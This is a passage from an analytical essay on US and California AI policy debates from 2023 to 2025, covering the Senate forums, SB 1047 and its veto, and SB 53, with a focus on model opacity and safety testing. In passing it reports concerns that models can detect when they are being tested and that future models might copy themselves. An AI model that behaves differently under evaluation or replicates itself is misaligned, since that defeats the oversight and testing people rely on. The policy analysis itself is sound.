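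Ng also estimated the risk of extinction over the next 100 years. He put the chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 0.1%. He gave less than 1% to the chance that other systems fail to stop it, and less than 1% to the chance that it gains the means:

$$
0.001 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}
$$

Ng offered this as an illustration and called his assumptions debatable. His real disagreement with Bengio is over the first number. Ng justified it partly by saying that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law and do no harm. But a model can know this without having those goals, and according to Bengio nobody could verify what goals a model had. If the first number were 10%, the result would be 1 in 100,000. Multiplying is also correct only if each later number is the probability of a step given that the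 earlier ones have happened, and a system whose goals nobody can inspect might be harder than usual for others to stop.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the senators the best evidence against Casado. Two months earlier, his company had published the sparse-autoencoder research that Casado may have had in mind. Yet in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), Kaplan called understanding neural networks "a very difficult problem", though he was optimistic about it. He hoped researchers might eventually be able to check a model much as programmers review code, which Casado's argument assumed they could already do.

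Kaplan offered Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, as a prototype for regulation, but he did not ask for a particular law. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training if its safeguards fell behind the danger its models posed. A company can withdraw such a promise, and in February 2026 Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" reported that Anthropic had loosened this one.

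*Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) describes the team Mądry led at OpenAI, which would measure models' dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also describes the company's plans for acting on the results. Mądry made no claim about models' internals and did not ask for any law.

### What the participants stood to gain

| Participant | Claim about understanding | Proposal | Possible interest |
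|---|---|---|---|
| Capps | Neural networks are opaque, but readable systems exist. | Require transparency for life-affecting decisions. | Howso's product was designed to provide such transparency. |
| Russell | Language models' internals are largely impossible to understand. | Make developers prove safety before release. | He had no product to sell, but his research is on controlling AI. |
| Bengio | Nobody can verify a model's goals. | Make developers demonstrate safety, and fund public research. | The money would go to his field. |
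| Bourgon | Nobody really understands how the models work. | License development and require tests. | MIRI's work depends on people taking the risk seriously. |
| Kaplan | Understanding is difficult but achievable. | Use company policies as a prototype for rules. | The rules might resemble Anthropic's own. |
| Mądry | None. | No law; OpenAI would run its own evaluations. | OpenAI would keep control of its tests. |
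| Ng | Advanced systems know that people want them to do no harm. | Regulate applications, and require large platforms to share information. | AI Fund backs start-ups that build with AI. |

Ng wrote that large companies exaggerate dangers to get rules that keep out competitors, and that nonprofits invent "phantoms" to raise money. These suspicions are reasonable, but they apply to almost everyone in the table, including Ng, so they can't settle which claims are true. Motives are more informative when someone makes a claim against his own interest. Kaplan's caution is more credible because Anthropic would have gained a great deal from saying it could explain its models.

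### What the senators wrote in May 2024

Schumer and his three colleagues, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a "roadmap" for legislation in May 2024. They wrote that AI systems, which some people call "black boxes", may raise questions about whether companies are obeying existing laws. They added that "the opaque nature of some AI systems may be unacceptable" wherever US law requires that people clearly understand an automated system.

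This is a more hesitant version of the European Commission's 2021 argument that opacity makes existing law harder to enforce. The senators did not name a law that requires such an understanding, though Capps had given them a good example in November. The US consumer finance regulator had confirmed that lenders must tell applicants why they were refused credit, even if the lenders use an algorithm they don't understand well enough to do so. A lender that can't give the reasons has to change its system or stop using it for credit decisions.

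The senators asked committees to look for gaps in existing law and, if necessary, to write requirements for high-risk uses, which might cover explainability or testing. They also asked committees to explore "if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary", although Schumer, one of the senators, had said eleven months earlier, in June 2023, that Congress needed to require explanations from companies. The roadmap has a chapter with "Explainability" in its title, but none of the recommendations in that chapter mentions explainability.

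The senators were more definite about money, and wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence. They included transparency and explainability among the research topics but gave no figure for explainability, so readers can't tell how much of a priority it was.

The senators encouraged companies to evaluate their systems in detail and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards, but they proposed no penalty for companies that ignored this request. They did not decide whether to require tests. Instead, they asked committees to work out when the law should require them before release, and to look for substitute measures where tests could not determine what a model was capable of.

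The four senators neither repeated nor answered Casado's claim. It probably did not persuade them, since they referred to "the opaque nature of some AI systems" and so seem to have assumed that some systems were still opaque. On open-source models, the subject Casado cared about most, they only asked committees to investigate how open and closed releases differ. They linked to the participants' statements in an appendix but did not indicate that some of the statements contradict each other on a matter of fact.

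The senators' aim of identifying areas of consensus helps explain this silence. Kaplan and Bourgon could both support research into dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone would soon understand a neural network, so the senators could recommend the research without settling that question. Before writing a strict explainability law, they would have had to find out whether companies could obey it.

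It is hard to trace the recommendations to particular participants. After its director took part in the November forum, OpenMined announced that it had contributed to the roadmap on transparency and explainability. The senators did recommend research on privacy-enhancing technologies, the kind of tool OpenMined builds, but their purpose was to keep personal information out of AI systems. Trask had wanted to use these technologies to let outsiders study the systems.

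### September 2024: the argument for waiting, turned round

On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from people who had worked inside AI companies or overseen them, including Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), Toner said that companies often call regulation premature, arguing that researchers still know too little about how AI works and how to make it safe. She objected that the same companies were building ever more advanced systems without that knowledge, under pressure from investors and competitors.

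Her reply shows that ignorance is at least as good a reason to be careful about building AI as about regulating it. It does not show that any particular rule would work, and a badly designed rule could still do harm. Toner proposed measures that would be useful under uncertainty, including disclosure, independent audits, whistleblower protections, and research on how to measure what AI systems can do.

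William Saunders, who had worked on safety research at OpenAI, told the senators that nobody knew how to ensure that AI as capable as people would be safe and controlled. He wanted outsiders to test models before and after release, because developers in a hurry might miss a dangerous ability. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, said the industry had been on a path to creating systems it "didn't fully understand". She recommended publicly funding research on how a model's inputs affect its outputs, and requiring documentation and disclosure.

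Hawley read out Altman's 2023 assurance that OpenAI "conducts extensive testing" and brings in outside experts before any release, and asked Toner whether it was accurate. She said the company's work could be described that way, but the important questions were how much testing is enough and who decides. As an example, she said Microsoft had made GPT-4 available to tens of thousands of people in India without approval from the internal board it had set up with OpenAI to clear releases. She also said that the expert OpenAI had hired to run its preparedness team, which Mądry had described to the forum, no longer had that job. Her examples concern what companies do with their safety procedures, and would be just as worrying if scientists understood the models perfectly.

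Senator Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, raised another kind of ignorance, the government's own. He doubted that the government could regulate an industry without expertise close to the industry's, and said it was tough to regulate something "if you don't understand it". Congress could gain some of that expertise by hiring engineers, as the Foundation for American Innovation had suggested, but they would find the models as opaque as everyone else does.

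### What became law

Blumenthal and Hawley drafted a framework with licences, an independent oversight body and disclosure duties, but Congress did not pass it. The roadmap named six bills by number, including one to give researchers access to computing power and data. None of the six appears to have become law before that Congress ended in January 2025, and Congress did not approve the emergency money for AI research. The Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which was in line with the roadmap's recommendation to protect children online, but the House never voted on it.

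The clearest success among the roadmap's civilian proposals was the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, after Schumer's party had lost its majority. The four senators had supported considering a law against sharing intimate images of people without their consent. The act made sharing such images a crime, including AI-generated ones, and gave online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Prosecutors can enforce the ban without knowing how a model produced an image.

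## California's SB 1047, 2024: ignorance as a reason to test and as a reason to wait

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to require companies to test AI models. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Most people in the debate agreed that they knew too little about the next generation of models. Wiener and his supporters concluded that companies should have to test those models. Many opponents replied that people also knew too little about testing to write it into law.

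### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied only to models larger than any on the market when Wiener introduced it. From June, the main threshold was a training run that used more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost over $100 million in computing power. The computation threshold was ten times the EU's. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with a trillion parameters would reach $10^{26}$ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

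The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, sets out what the developer of such a model would have to do. Before training, it would have to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol that named specific tests. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and put reasonable safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Afterwards, it would have 72 hours to report any safety incident.

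The bill defined critical harms narrowly. They included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included serious crimes that a model committed on its own, if the harm was on the same scale.

Suppose a company worried that its next model might help somebody make a dangerous virus. Its protocol might call for biologists to question the model for several weeks, and specify which answers would count as dangerous and what the company would do if it got them. Nobody would have to explain how the network produced those answers. SB 1047 required testing and could block a model's release, but it did not include an interpretability duty like the one the European Parliament had proposed a year earlier.

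The legislature changed the bill several times, and the amendments of August 2024 were the most important.

| | March version | June version | Final version, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | Rule out dangerous capabilities, or take precautions | Give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risk |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory every year from 2026 |
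| Supervision | A new Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | A nine-member board but no division |
| False certification | Perjury, a crime | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties |
| Main publications | Anonymised incident reports | Incident reports and summaries of developers' certifications | Developers' own protocols and audit reports, with sensitive parts removed |

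"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence law. A court asks what a careful company would have done given what people knew at the time, so a developer that used the best available tests would have a good defence even if the tests missed something. The August amendments also largely limited the state attorney general to seeking penalties after harm had occurred or when it was imminent. Under the amendments, people who modified somebody else's model through further training (fine-tuning) would become responsible for it only if they spent more than $10 million doing so.

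Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. It told the legislature in July that best practices in AI safety were still the subject of original research, so the state should punish companies that caused catastrophes rather than prescribe precautions in advance. Wiener publicly acknowledged accepting many of its suggestions, which is unusually clear evidence that an argument about immature science changed a bill. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it said it was not certain.

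### The case for testing: nobody knew what the next models could do

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quoted Wiener's clearest technical reason for testing in April. He wrote that a model's average performance rises fairly predictably with the computation used to train it, but its performance on any single task is harder to predict. A company might therefore be confident that its next model would be better in general and have no idea whether it could plan a cyberattack. "Without testing it is impossible to rule out" dangerous capabilities, he wrote. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, quoted a similar warning from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR said it was "no longer obvious" that models more capable than GPT-4 would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm.

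This is ignorance about what a model can do, which is different from ignorance about how it works. Biologists who tested a model thoroughly might know that it could help make a virus without knowing why. The two are connected, because engineers who could read a model's abilities from its parameters would need fewer tests. But the bill's leading supporters seldom made this connection, and they did not base their case on the claim that nobody understands how neural networks work.

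The most eminent of them were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. In their 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, they called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They conceded that the exact nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but judged them probable and serious enough to make testing necessary. Eight months earlier, Russell had told the US Senate that the insides of language models were largely impossible to understand and that developers should have to prove their systems safe. In California he endorsed a much weaker rule and did not mention opacity, and he and his co-signatories described themselves as "some of the experts who understand these systems most".

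The professors wrote that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This was a poor argument, because a company can be certain that its model is harmless and still object to paying for audits or to the risk of being sued by an attorney general who disagrees. Their comparison with aircraft and medicines was better. Those industries became safe through deliberate effort by companies and governments, and the professors cited Boeing as a case where regulators had relaxed their rules with horrific results.

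Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, was more modest about the danger. He said that existing models could not cause the harms in the bill, that the next generation probably couldn't either, and that perhaps no model ever would. In that case, he wrote, developers would have little to do beyond testing. This makes the bill a kind of insurance, and its value depends on how much the tests cost and how well they work. Wiener said little about how well they work, but he assured developers that if they tested a powerful model and found no sign of extremely dangerous capabilities, "then you're in the clear". That overstated what the tests can show, because a pass is only weak evidence that an opaque model is safe.

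### How the committee staff weighed the experts

Committee staff in Sacramento write an analysis of each bill before legislators vote on it. The staff who wrote the two analyses of SB 1047 had to decide between experts who disagreed. They mostly relied on the experts' reputations to judge the size of the danger and on their own reading to judge the wording of the bill.

Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies, told the Senate committee that the bill forced developers to write "speculative fiction" about threats with "no basis in reality". The committee's staff replied that the claim contradicted public statements by industry leaders and leading academics. They cited the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and quoted Hinton and Bengio in support of the bill, calling each a "godfather"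 of AI. These citations were a sensible way to show that the concern was not fringe, but they did not show that the risk was large. The staff did not compare the evidence on each side or mention that other distinguished researchers were sceptical.

The staff took the same approach to whether companies could do the tests, quoting Sam Altman's assurance to the US Senate that OpenAI conducted extensive testing and the promises that seven companies had made to the White House in 2023. These statements are good evidence that companies could run some tests, but much weaker evidence that the tests could detect the harms named in the bill. The White House had said that the promised testing guards against major risks in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, but the passage the staff quoted gives no evidence of how well it works.

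The staff were more sceptical when they could check an objection against the bill's text. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of a "perpetual catch-22", arguing that developers could not know whether a model was safe until they had trained and tested it, but could not train it until they had declared it safe. The Senate committee's staff pointed out that the bill only told developers to determine, before training, *whether* they could make such a declaration. Developers who could not make it were still allowed to go ahead with precautions. The staff did not discuss the interpretability of AI models, but they accepted that much of the bill's wording was vague and worried that its frequent use of "reasonable" harmed the "interpretability of the bill".

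In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the chamber's objection again and treated it as a real problem. Its staff said that asking developers to assess a model "before it exists" was confusing. The chamber had used the objection to argue against the bill, but the committee responded by making the bill apply to more models. It removed the exemption for models that developers declared harmless in advance, so every developer above the threshold would have to do a risk assessment.

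The Assembly staff were also more open than the bill's sponsors about what was not known. When asked whether GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, they said it was possible but unlikely. They added that models above the computation threshold might be "completely harmless" and that smaller ones might one day be dangerous. They therefore gave the proposed Frontier Model Division the power to change the threshold starting in 2027.

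Their most interesting doubt concerned fine-tuning. In the June version, the original developer stayed responsible for modified copies of its model unless somebody fine-tuned one with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is 30% of the computation that brought a model under the bill in the first place. The staff compared this with leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and with OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000:

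$$
\frac{200{,}000}{13{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{65{,}000{,}000}
$$

A stranger could thus alter a model with a tiny fraction of its original training, and the developer would have to anticipate what millions of such alterations might do. The staff wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible". They were right to worry, since a company can test the model it releases and copies it has fine-tuned itself, but not every version other people might make. The $10 million threshold the legislature added in August did not remove the problem, because altering a model's behaviour can cost far less than that.

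### "Still in its infancy": the case for waiting

Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the opponents' most serious argument about science. In a letter to Wiener of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She argued that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations companies would need in order to comply were badly underdeveloped. Developers did not yet have a standardised evaluation that would let them confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm, so she thought it made no sense to base legal liability on one. She urged the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

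Lofgren and seven other California Democrats wrote to Newsom on 15 August. According to the San Francisco Chronicle (2024), they said that methods for understanding and regulating AI were still in their infancy. They also warned of risks to the state's economy "with very little public safety benefit" (quoted by PYMNTS). Four days later Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another Silicon Valley Democrat in Congress, wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly about the amended bill (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They praised several amendments but still called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and saw no evidentiary basis for such a restrictive law.

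They cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, as an example of how unsettled the field was. Other researchers had reported that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Schaeffer and his colleagues argued that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability $p$, and so gets the whole sum right with probability $p^5$. If $p$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 as models grow, the share of perfect answers rises from 3% to 59%, and a researcher who counts only perfect answers will see the ability appear suddenly.

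This is a fair warning against treating every jump as a mystery, and it offers some hope of predicting what a model will be able to do. But it gives a regulator little comfort, because the steeper of the two curves is the one that matters when somebody follows a model's instructions for making a weapon and needs every step to be right.

Industry groups made similar arguments about measurement. Two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), told Newsom that measurement science and metrics "remain in their infancy" and wanted the federal AI Safety Institute to develop them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements "premature". OpenAI (2024) also opposed the bill and stressed its support for federal regulation.

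Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that scientists knew too little to make the bill's rules workable. Its chief legal officer wrote to Wiener on 2 August that a "lack of standardized metrics and benchmarks for assessing AI safety" would make audits difficult for both auditors and the companies they examined. In late 2023 the firm had argued that scientists knew enough to make heavy rules unnecessary, telling Biden and the US Senate that the AI industry had solved the black-box problem. The two claims do not strictly contradict each other, since engineers might be able to explain a model without agreeing on how to score its safety. But anyone who could explain a model's reasoning would already have much of what they needed to assess it.

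The version of the bill that the firm criticised required a senior officer to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms a model might reasonably cause and how likely the company's precautions were to fail. The firm's best point was that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates useless to readers. That seems plausible when nobody can measure the dangers well. The legislature removed the criminal penalty that month, though an officer worried about civil penalties might still write a long list.

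Other prominent opponents relied mainly on objections that even perfect safety tests would not have answered. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, feared the bill would harm open-source development, and CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, reported that she called it "overly and arbitrarily restrictive". Andrew Ng repeated the argument he had made to the US Senate, that governments should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. In a joint letter with R Street and several other groups, NetChoice (2024) likewise objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

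### What the supporters answered

Wiener had addressed the science of testing before Lofgren raised it. In his open letter of 20 May, he wrote that the bill required testing informed by academic research, industry practice and "the existing state of the art". He agreed that reducing the risk to zero was impossible and said the bill did not require it. He added that the tests companies were already running would substantially meet the requirements, and that NIST, the federal standards agency, was working on more precise ones. After the House Democrats wrote to Newsom in August, the San Francisco Chronicle reported a reply from Wiener that was about politics. He said that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation since the days of floppy disks.

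Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, gave a more detailed answer in *Setting the Record Straight*. He rejected the idea that society should wait for "perfect information" before reducing a risk. He wrote that the bill required developers to take reasonable care to test their models because models can behave in unexpected ways. He noted that the leading companies had promised the White House to do much the same.

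Lofgren had asked only for standardised evaluations, not perfect information, so Gandhi's first point partly addressed a position she didn't hold. His correction of her account of the bill was stronger. She had written that companies would have to adhere to NIST guidance that did not yet exist. This resembled the March version, which required developers to implement "covered guidance" from NIST and others, but by June they only had to consider it. Gandhi also pointed out that NIST had published detailed guidance in July, though its document on the misuse of large models was a draft for public comment.

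Some opponents continued to describe the bill as stricter than it was. On 6 September, after the final vote, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that SB 1047 demanded "unrealistic guarantees". Even before August, according to Andreessen Horowitz's letter, the bill had stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, and by September it required only reasonable care. Bengio (2024), replying to Li in August, called the bill's requirements light and measured, which was closer to the text, at least for the testing duties.

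The case for waiting was stronger against some parts of the bill than others. It was weak against the duty to test because, as Casper and colleagues later argued, duties to test and document help produce the missing evidence. Even a crude test is useful if it finds a danger. If biologists with no standard method find that a model can guide a student through making a virus, the company has learned something important.

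The case for waiting was much stronger against the ban on release. A developer had to decide whether the remaining risk was "unreasonable", and the attorney general might later disagree. If two companies tested similar models and found that each helped amateurs complete six of the ten steps towards a weapon, one might release its model with a filter and the other might withhold its own. Without an accepted way to turn six steps out of ten into a level of risk, it is hard to say which company acted reasonably. Wiener could correctly answer that courts apply such standards to new technologies all the time, and that California's negligence law already covered AI developers. But that means a judge or jury would settle the question after a disaster, with little help from science.

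Because the science was immature, the bill could also have been too weak, a point few of its opponents mentioned. Companies would have written their own protocols and chosen their own tests. Without a standard, it is hard to fault a company for picking easy tests, and auditors can confirm that it followed its protocol without learning much about the model. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee had seen part of this problem in April, when they suggested mandatory outside audits and wanted concrete benchmarks that prosecutors could enforce.

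The two sides were closer on disclosure. Lofgren and Eshoo supported the bill's whistleblower protections and welcomed its public reporting requirements, which they thought would reveal more about the risks of frontier models. A company can publish how it tested a model even if scientists don't agree that the tests are good. California took this approach the next year in a law, SB 53.

### Open models and interpretability research

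A coalition of organisations and individuals argued instead that the bill could undermine progress in interpretability and safety research by limiting access to future open models. Its *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, said that open-source AI had played an essential role in both fields.

The coalition gave no examples to support its claim about past research, but the claim was true, since outsiders need a model's parameters to study its internal workings. The Assembly committee's staff made a related point, that developer secrecy prevents independent experts from examining how closed models work inside.

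It is less certain that the bill would have reduced that access. It did not affect any existing open-weight model, as the coalition admitted, and it would have forbidden the release of future ones only if they posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. Most interpretability work at the time used models far below the $100 million threshold, and researchers could have kept using them.

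The coalition's argument is stronger for the largest models. Some behaviour, such as recognising a safety test, may appear only in very capable models, and outsiders cannot study the insides of an unpublished model. A developer that remained responsible for other people's cheap modifications would have had a good reason not to publish its model's parameters. If companies had stopped releasing such models, their own staff, who have a commercial interest in the results, would have done most of the research on them.

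This is still only one of the effects of publication to weigh. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, the harm from publishing it would be immediate and irreversible, while the gain in understanding would be gradual. Scientists can also study a dangerous model without everyone having a copy, for example in a secure laboratory. The coalition did not discuss such arrangements. Its argument is a good reason to give researchers access, and perhaps to limit developers' liability for what strangers do to their models, but a poor reason to drop the testing duties, which would have applied to closed models as well.

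### A claim missing from the debate

The coalition assumed that interpretability research still had progress to make, and everyone else seems to have assumed the same. In nine documents from the debate, nobody claimed that researchers already understood how the models work, or mentioned the features that Anthropic had found inside Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. The nine are the two committee analyses, Wiener's open letter, the professors' letter, Gandhi's reply, Lofgren's letter to Wiener, her letter with Eshoo, the R Street coalition's letter and Andreessen Horowitz's letter. Speakers in the floor debates, or people who wrote other letters, may have done so.

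The Senate analysis dates from April, and Wiener published his letter the day before Anthropic's results came out, so neither could have mentioned them. The other seven documents could have. Opponents might have cited the research as a sign that better ways of checking models were coming, and supporters might have cited the researchers' own warning that they had found only a small part of what was in the model.

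Both sides were probably silent about the research because neither needed it. The bill required tests of what a model does, and its opponents objected to those tests, to the liability attached to them, or to regulating models at all. Andreessen Horowitz had another reason to avoid the subject, because its partner Martin Casado had already conceded that the firm's earlier claim was untrue.

### The votes and the veto

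The State Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, which happened to be the day Anthropic published its results. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the changes the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the bill had become milder. The letters from Congress and industry may have contributed, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

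Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main technical argument was that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. By regulating only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote in his veto message, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

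The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had raised the first objection in the spring, when they told the Senate committee that small models could be much riskier than large ones. The second objection resembles Ng and NetChoice's argument for regulating uses. Neither objection depends on how well anyone understands a neural network, and Newsom did not discuss that.

He adopted only part of the argument about immature science. He objected to the evidence for this particular bill, calling AI a technology "still in its infancy" and refusing to accept a solution that was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. But he did not say that companies were unable to test their models, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

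One phrase suggests that the House Democrats influenced Newsom's wording here. Lofgren had told Wiener that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same eight words to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. Lofgren and her colleagues had also written to him directly, so his staff probably had one of their letters in front of them. The shared phrase does not show whether he would have signed the bill if they had not written to him.

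Newsom's argument about size was partly right. The computation threshold was a crude measure, as the Assembly's staff had said in June, but the final bill let a state agency revise it from 2027. Only the legislature could lower the $100 million cost threshold, so a dangerous model that cost less than that would have fallen outside the law, whatever was learned about it. This is a reason to cover more models, but a strange reason not to require testing of the largest ones, unless Newsom thought a partial law would make people careless about the rest. He offered no evidence that it would.

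Lofgren welcomed the veto and said that any framework for AI risk should be "based on empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to help develop rules with a better scientific basis. Meanwhile, California had no law requiring the developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks, so the companies could decide how much empirical data on those risks to collect.

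## California after the veto: the expert report and the disclosure law SB 53, 2025

The experts whom Newsom consulted after his veto published their report on 17 June 2025, and on 29 September he signed SB 53, a new bill by Wiener that drew on it. In the fight over SB 1047, both sides had talked mostly about what the next models would be able to do and how to test them, which nobody yet knew. In 2025 the experts and legislators talked mostly about what companies knew but did not disclose. They still used the word "opacity", usually to mean secrecy by developers.

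### The working group and its evidence

Three people led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers of its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Bommasani had worked on the Foundation Model Transparency Index and on Stanford's 2023 compromise proposal for the EU AI Act. Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047, reviewed a draft in March. The group did not argue for or against any particular bill.

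The group wrote that AI still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation, so legislators could not wait for trials like those doctors rely on. It therefore also counted history, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence. It pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. But physicists can make that prediction because they have a well-tested theory of how the weapon works, and nobody has a comparable theory of a large neural network.

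The group based its account of the technology mainly on the *International AI Safety Report* and documents the companies had published. It concluded that the evidence for some dangers had grown since the veto. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic had added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The group also warned that models can often detect when they are being tested, so tests may underestimate the harm the models could do. Testers had found all this by observing the models' behavior, without explaining its causes.

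Much of the group's interest in secrecy comes from its historical examples. Tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt about the harms of smoking, even though their own research had confirmed them. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted the course of global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company called such projections speculative. The group said it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

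These examples illustrate developer secrecy, but they are a poor match for model opacity, because ExxonMobil had forecasts that a court could have ordered it to hand over. The group's third main example, the early internet, is closer to the problem of opaque models. In 1988 the student Robert Tappan Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread beyond his control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Morris did not foresee this, even though he had written the program. The group used his story to argue for building safety in early.

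### Why the group recommended more than disclosure

The group based its finding of "systemic opacity" in the AI industry mainly on the 2024 Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers. Their average scores for disclosure were 47% on their models' risks, 31% on reducing those risks, and 15% on the models' effects after release. A company could raise all these scores without understanding its models any better.

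The group acknowledged this limit, writing that the value of transparency from developers "is naturally limited by the information these developers have", and that developers alone are "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology". This is the closest the group came to arguing from model opacity, and it used the point to recommend testing by outsiders, who are far more numerous and varied than a company's staff and don't depend on the company for money. Outsiders may ask a model things its engineers didn't think of, which shows how the model behaves but doesn't explain why.

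Companies' terms of service often forbid such research, so the group favoured a legal safe harbour for people who do it in the public interest. It also recommended an incident-reporting system, like those in other industries, to catch faults that every tester misses. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and users could report them voluntarily. A regulator who receives ten reports of the same failure can warn people about it before anyone has found the cause.

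The group did not propose requiring companies to explain their models' behaviour, and its discussion of free speech suggests one difficulty with such a requirement. US courts are more likely to accept compulsory disclosure if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A list of the tests a company ran would probably meet that standard, but its theory of why the model passed them might not.

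### The July version of SB 53

SB 53 began as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the State Senate passed it in that form by 37 votes to 0. Wiener added the disclosure requirements after the working group reported. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed the expanded bill for a hearing on 16 July.

The staff began with critics' argument that the evidence was too limited to justify regulation. They answered with the international report's "evidence dilemma", that acting early and waiting can both go wrong. They presented SB 53 as a light rule suited to this uncertainty. It set no standards for companies' safety plans and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess" catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company that did no testing could comply by admitting it, though few companies would want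 to.

Wiener agreed to amendments that strengthened this version. Companies would have to publish the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, and tell the attorney general when a model first reached one. They would have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, whereas SB 1047 would have required that ability. From 2030, they would also need an independent audit every year.

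To justify the audits, the staff quoted the working group's passage on how little developers understand, and compared a company that assesses itself to students who grade their own exams. Opponents could appeal to immature science here too. Commenters on the working group's draft had complained that AI auditing was immature and had no agreed standards. The staff replied that government should help the auditing market grow, and gave it four years to do so.

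The audits would have revealed less than the comparison with exams suggests. An auditor would have checked whether the company had followed its own plan, and whether the plan was clear enough to judge that. If a company had promised that biologists would question its model for two days, the auditor would have checked that they did, but would not have had to judge whether two days was enough.

Another clause in the July bill came closer to addressing model opacity. At each release, a company would have had to publish its reasons for releasing the model and any limitations in the assessments behind that decision. If the model could tell when it was being tested, the company would presumably have had to disclose that good test results might not hold in ordinary use.

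### What the September amendments removed

Amendments of 5 September narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) considered again on 11 September no longer required audits, and it set the maximum penalty at $1 million, down from $10 million. It also dropped whistleblower protection for contractors, which the staff noted left outside red-teamers and auditors unprotected. Companies would send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they used internally, instead of publishing the assessments.

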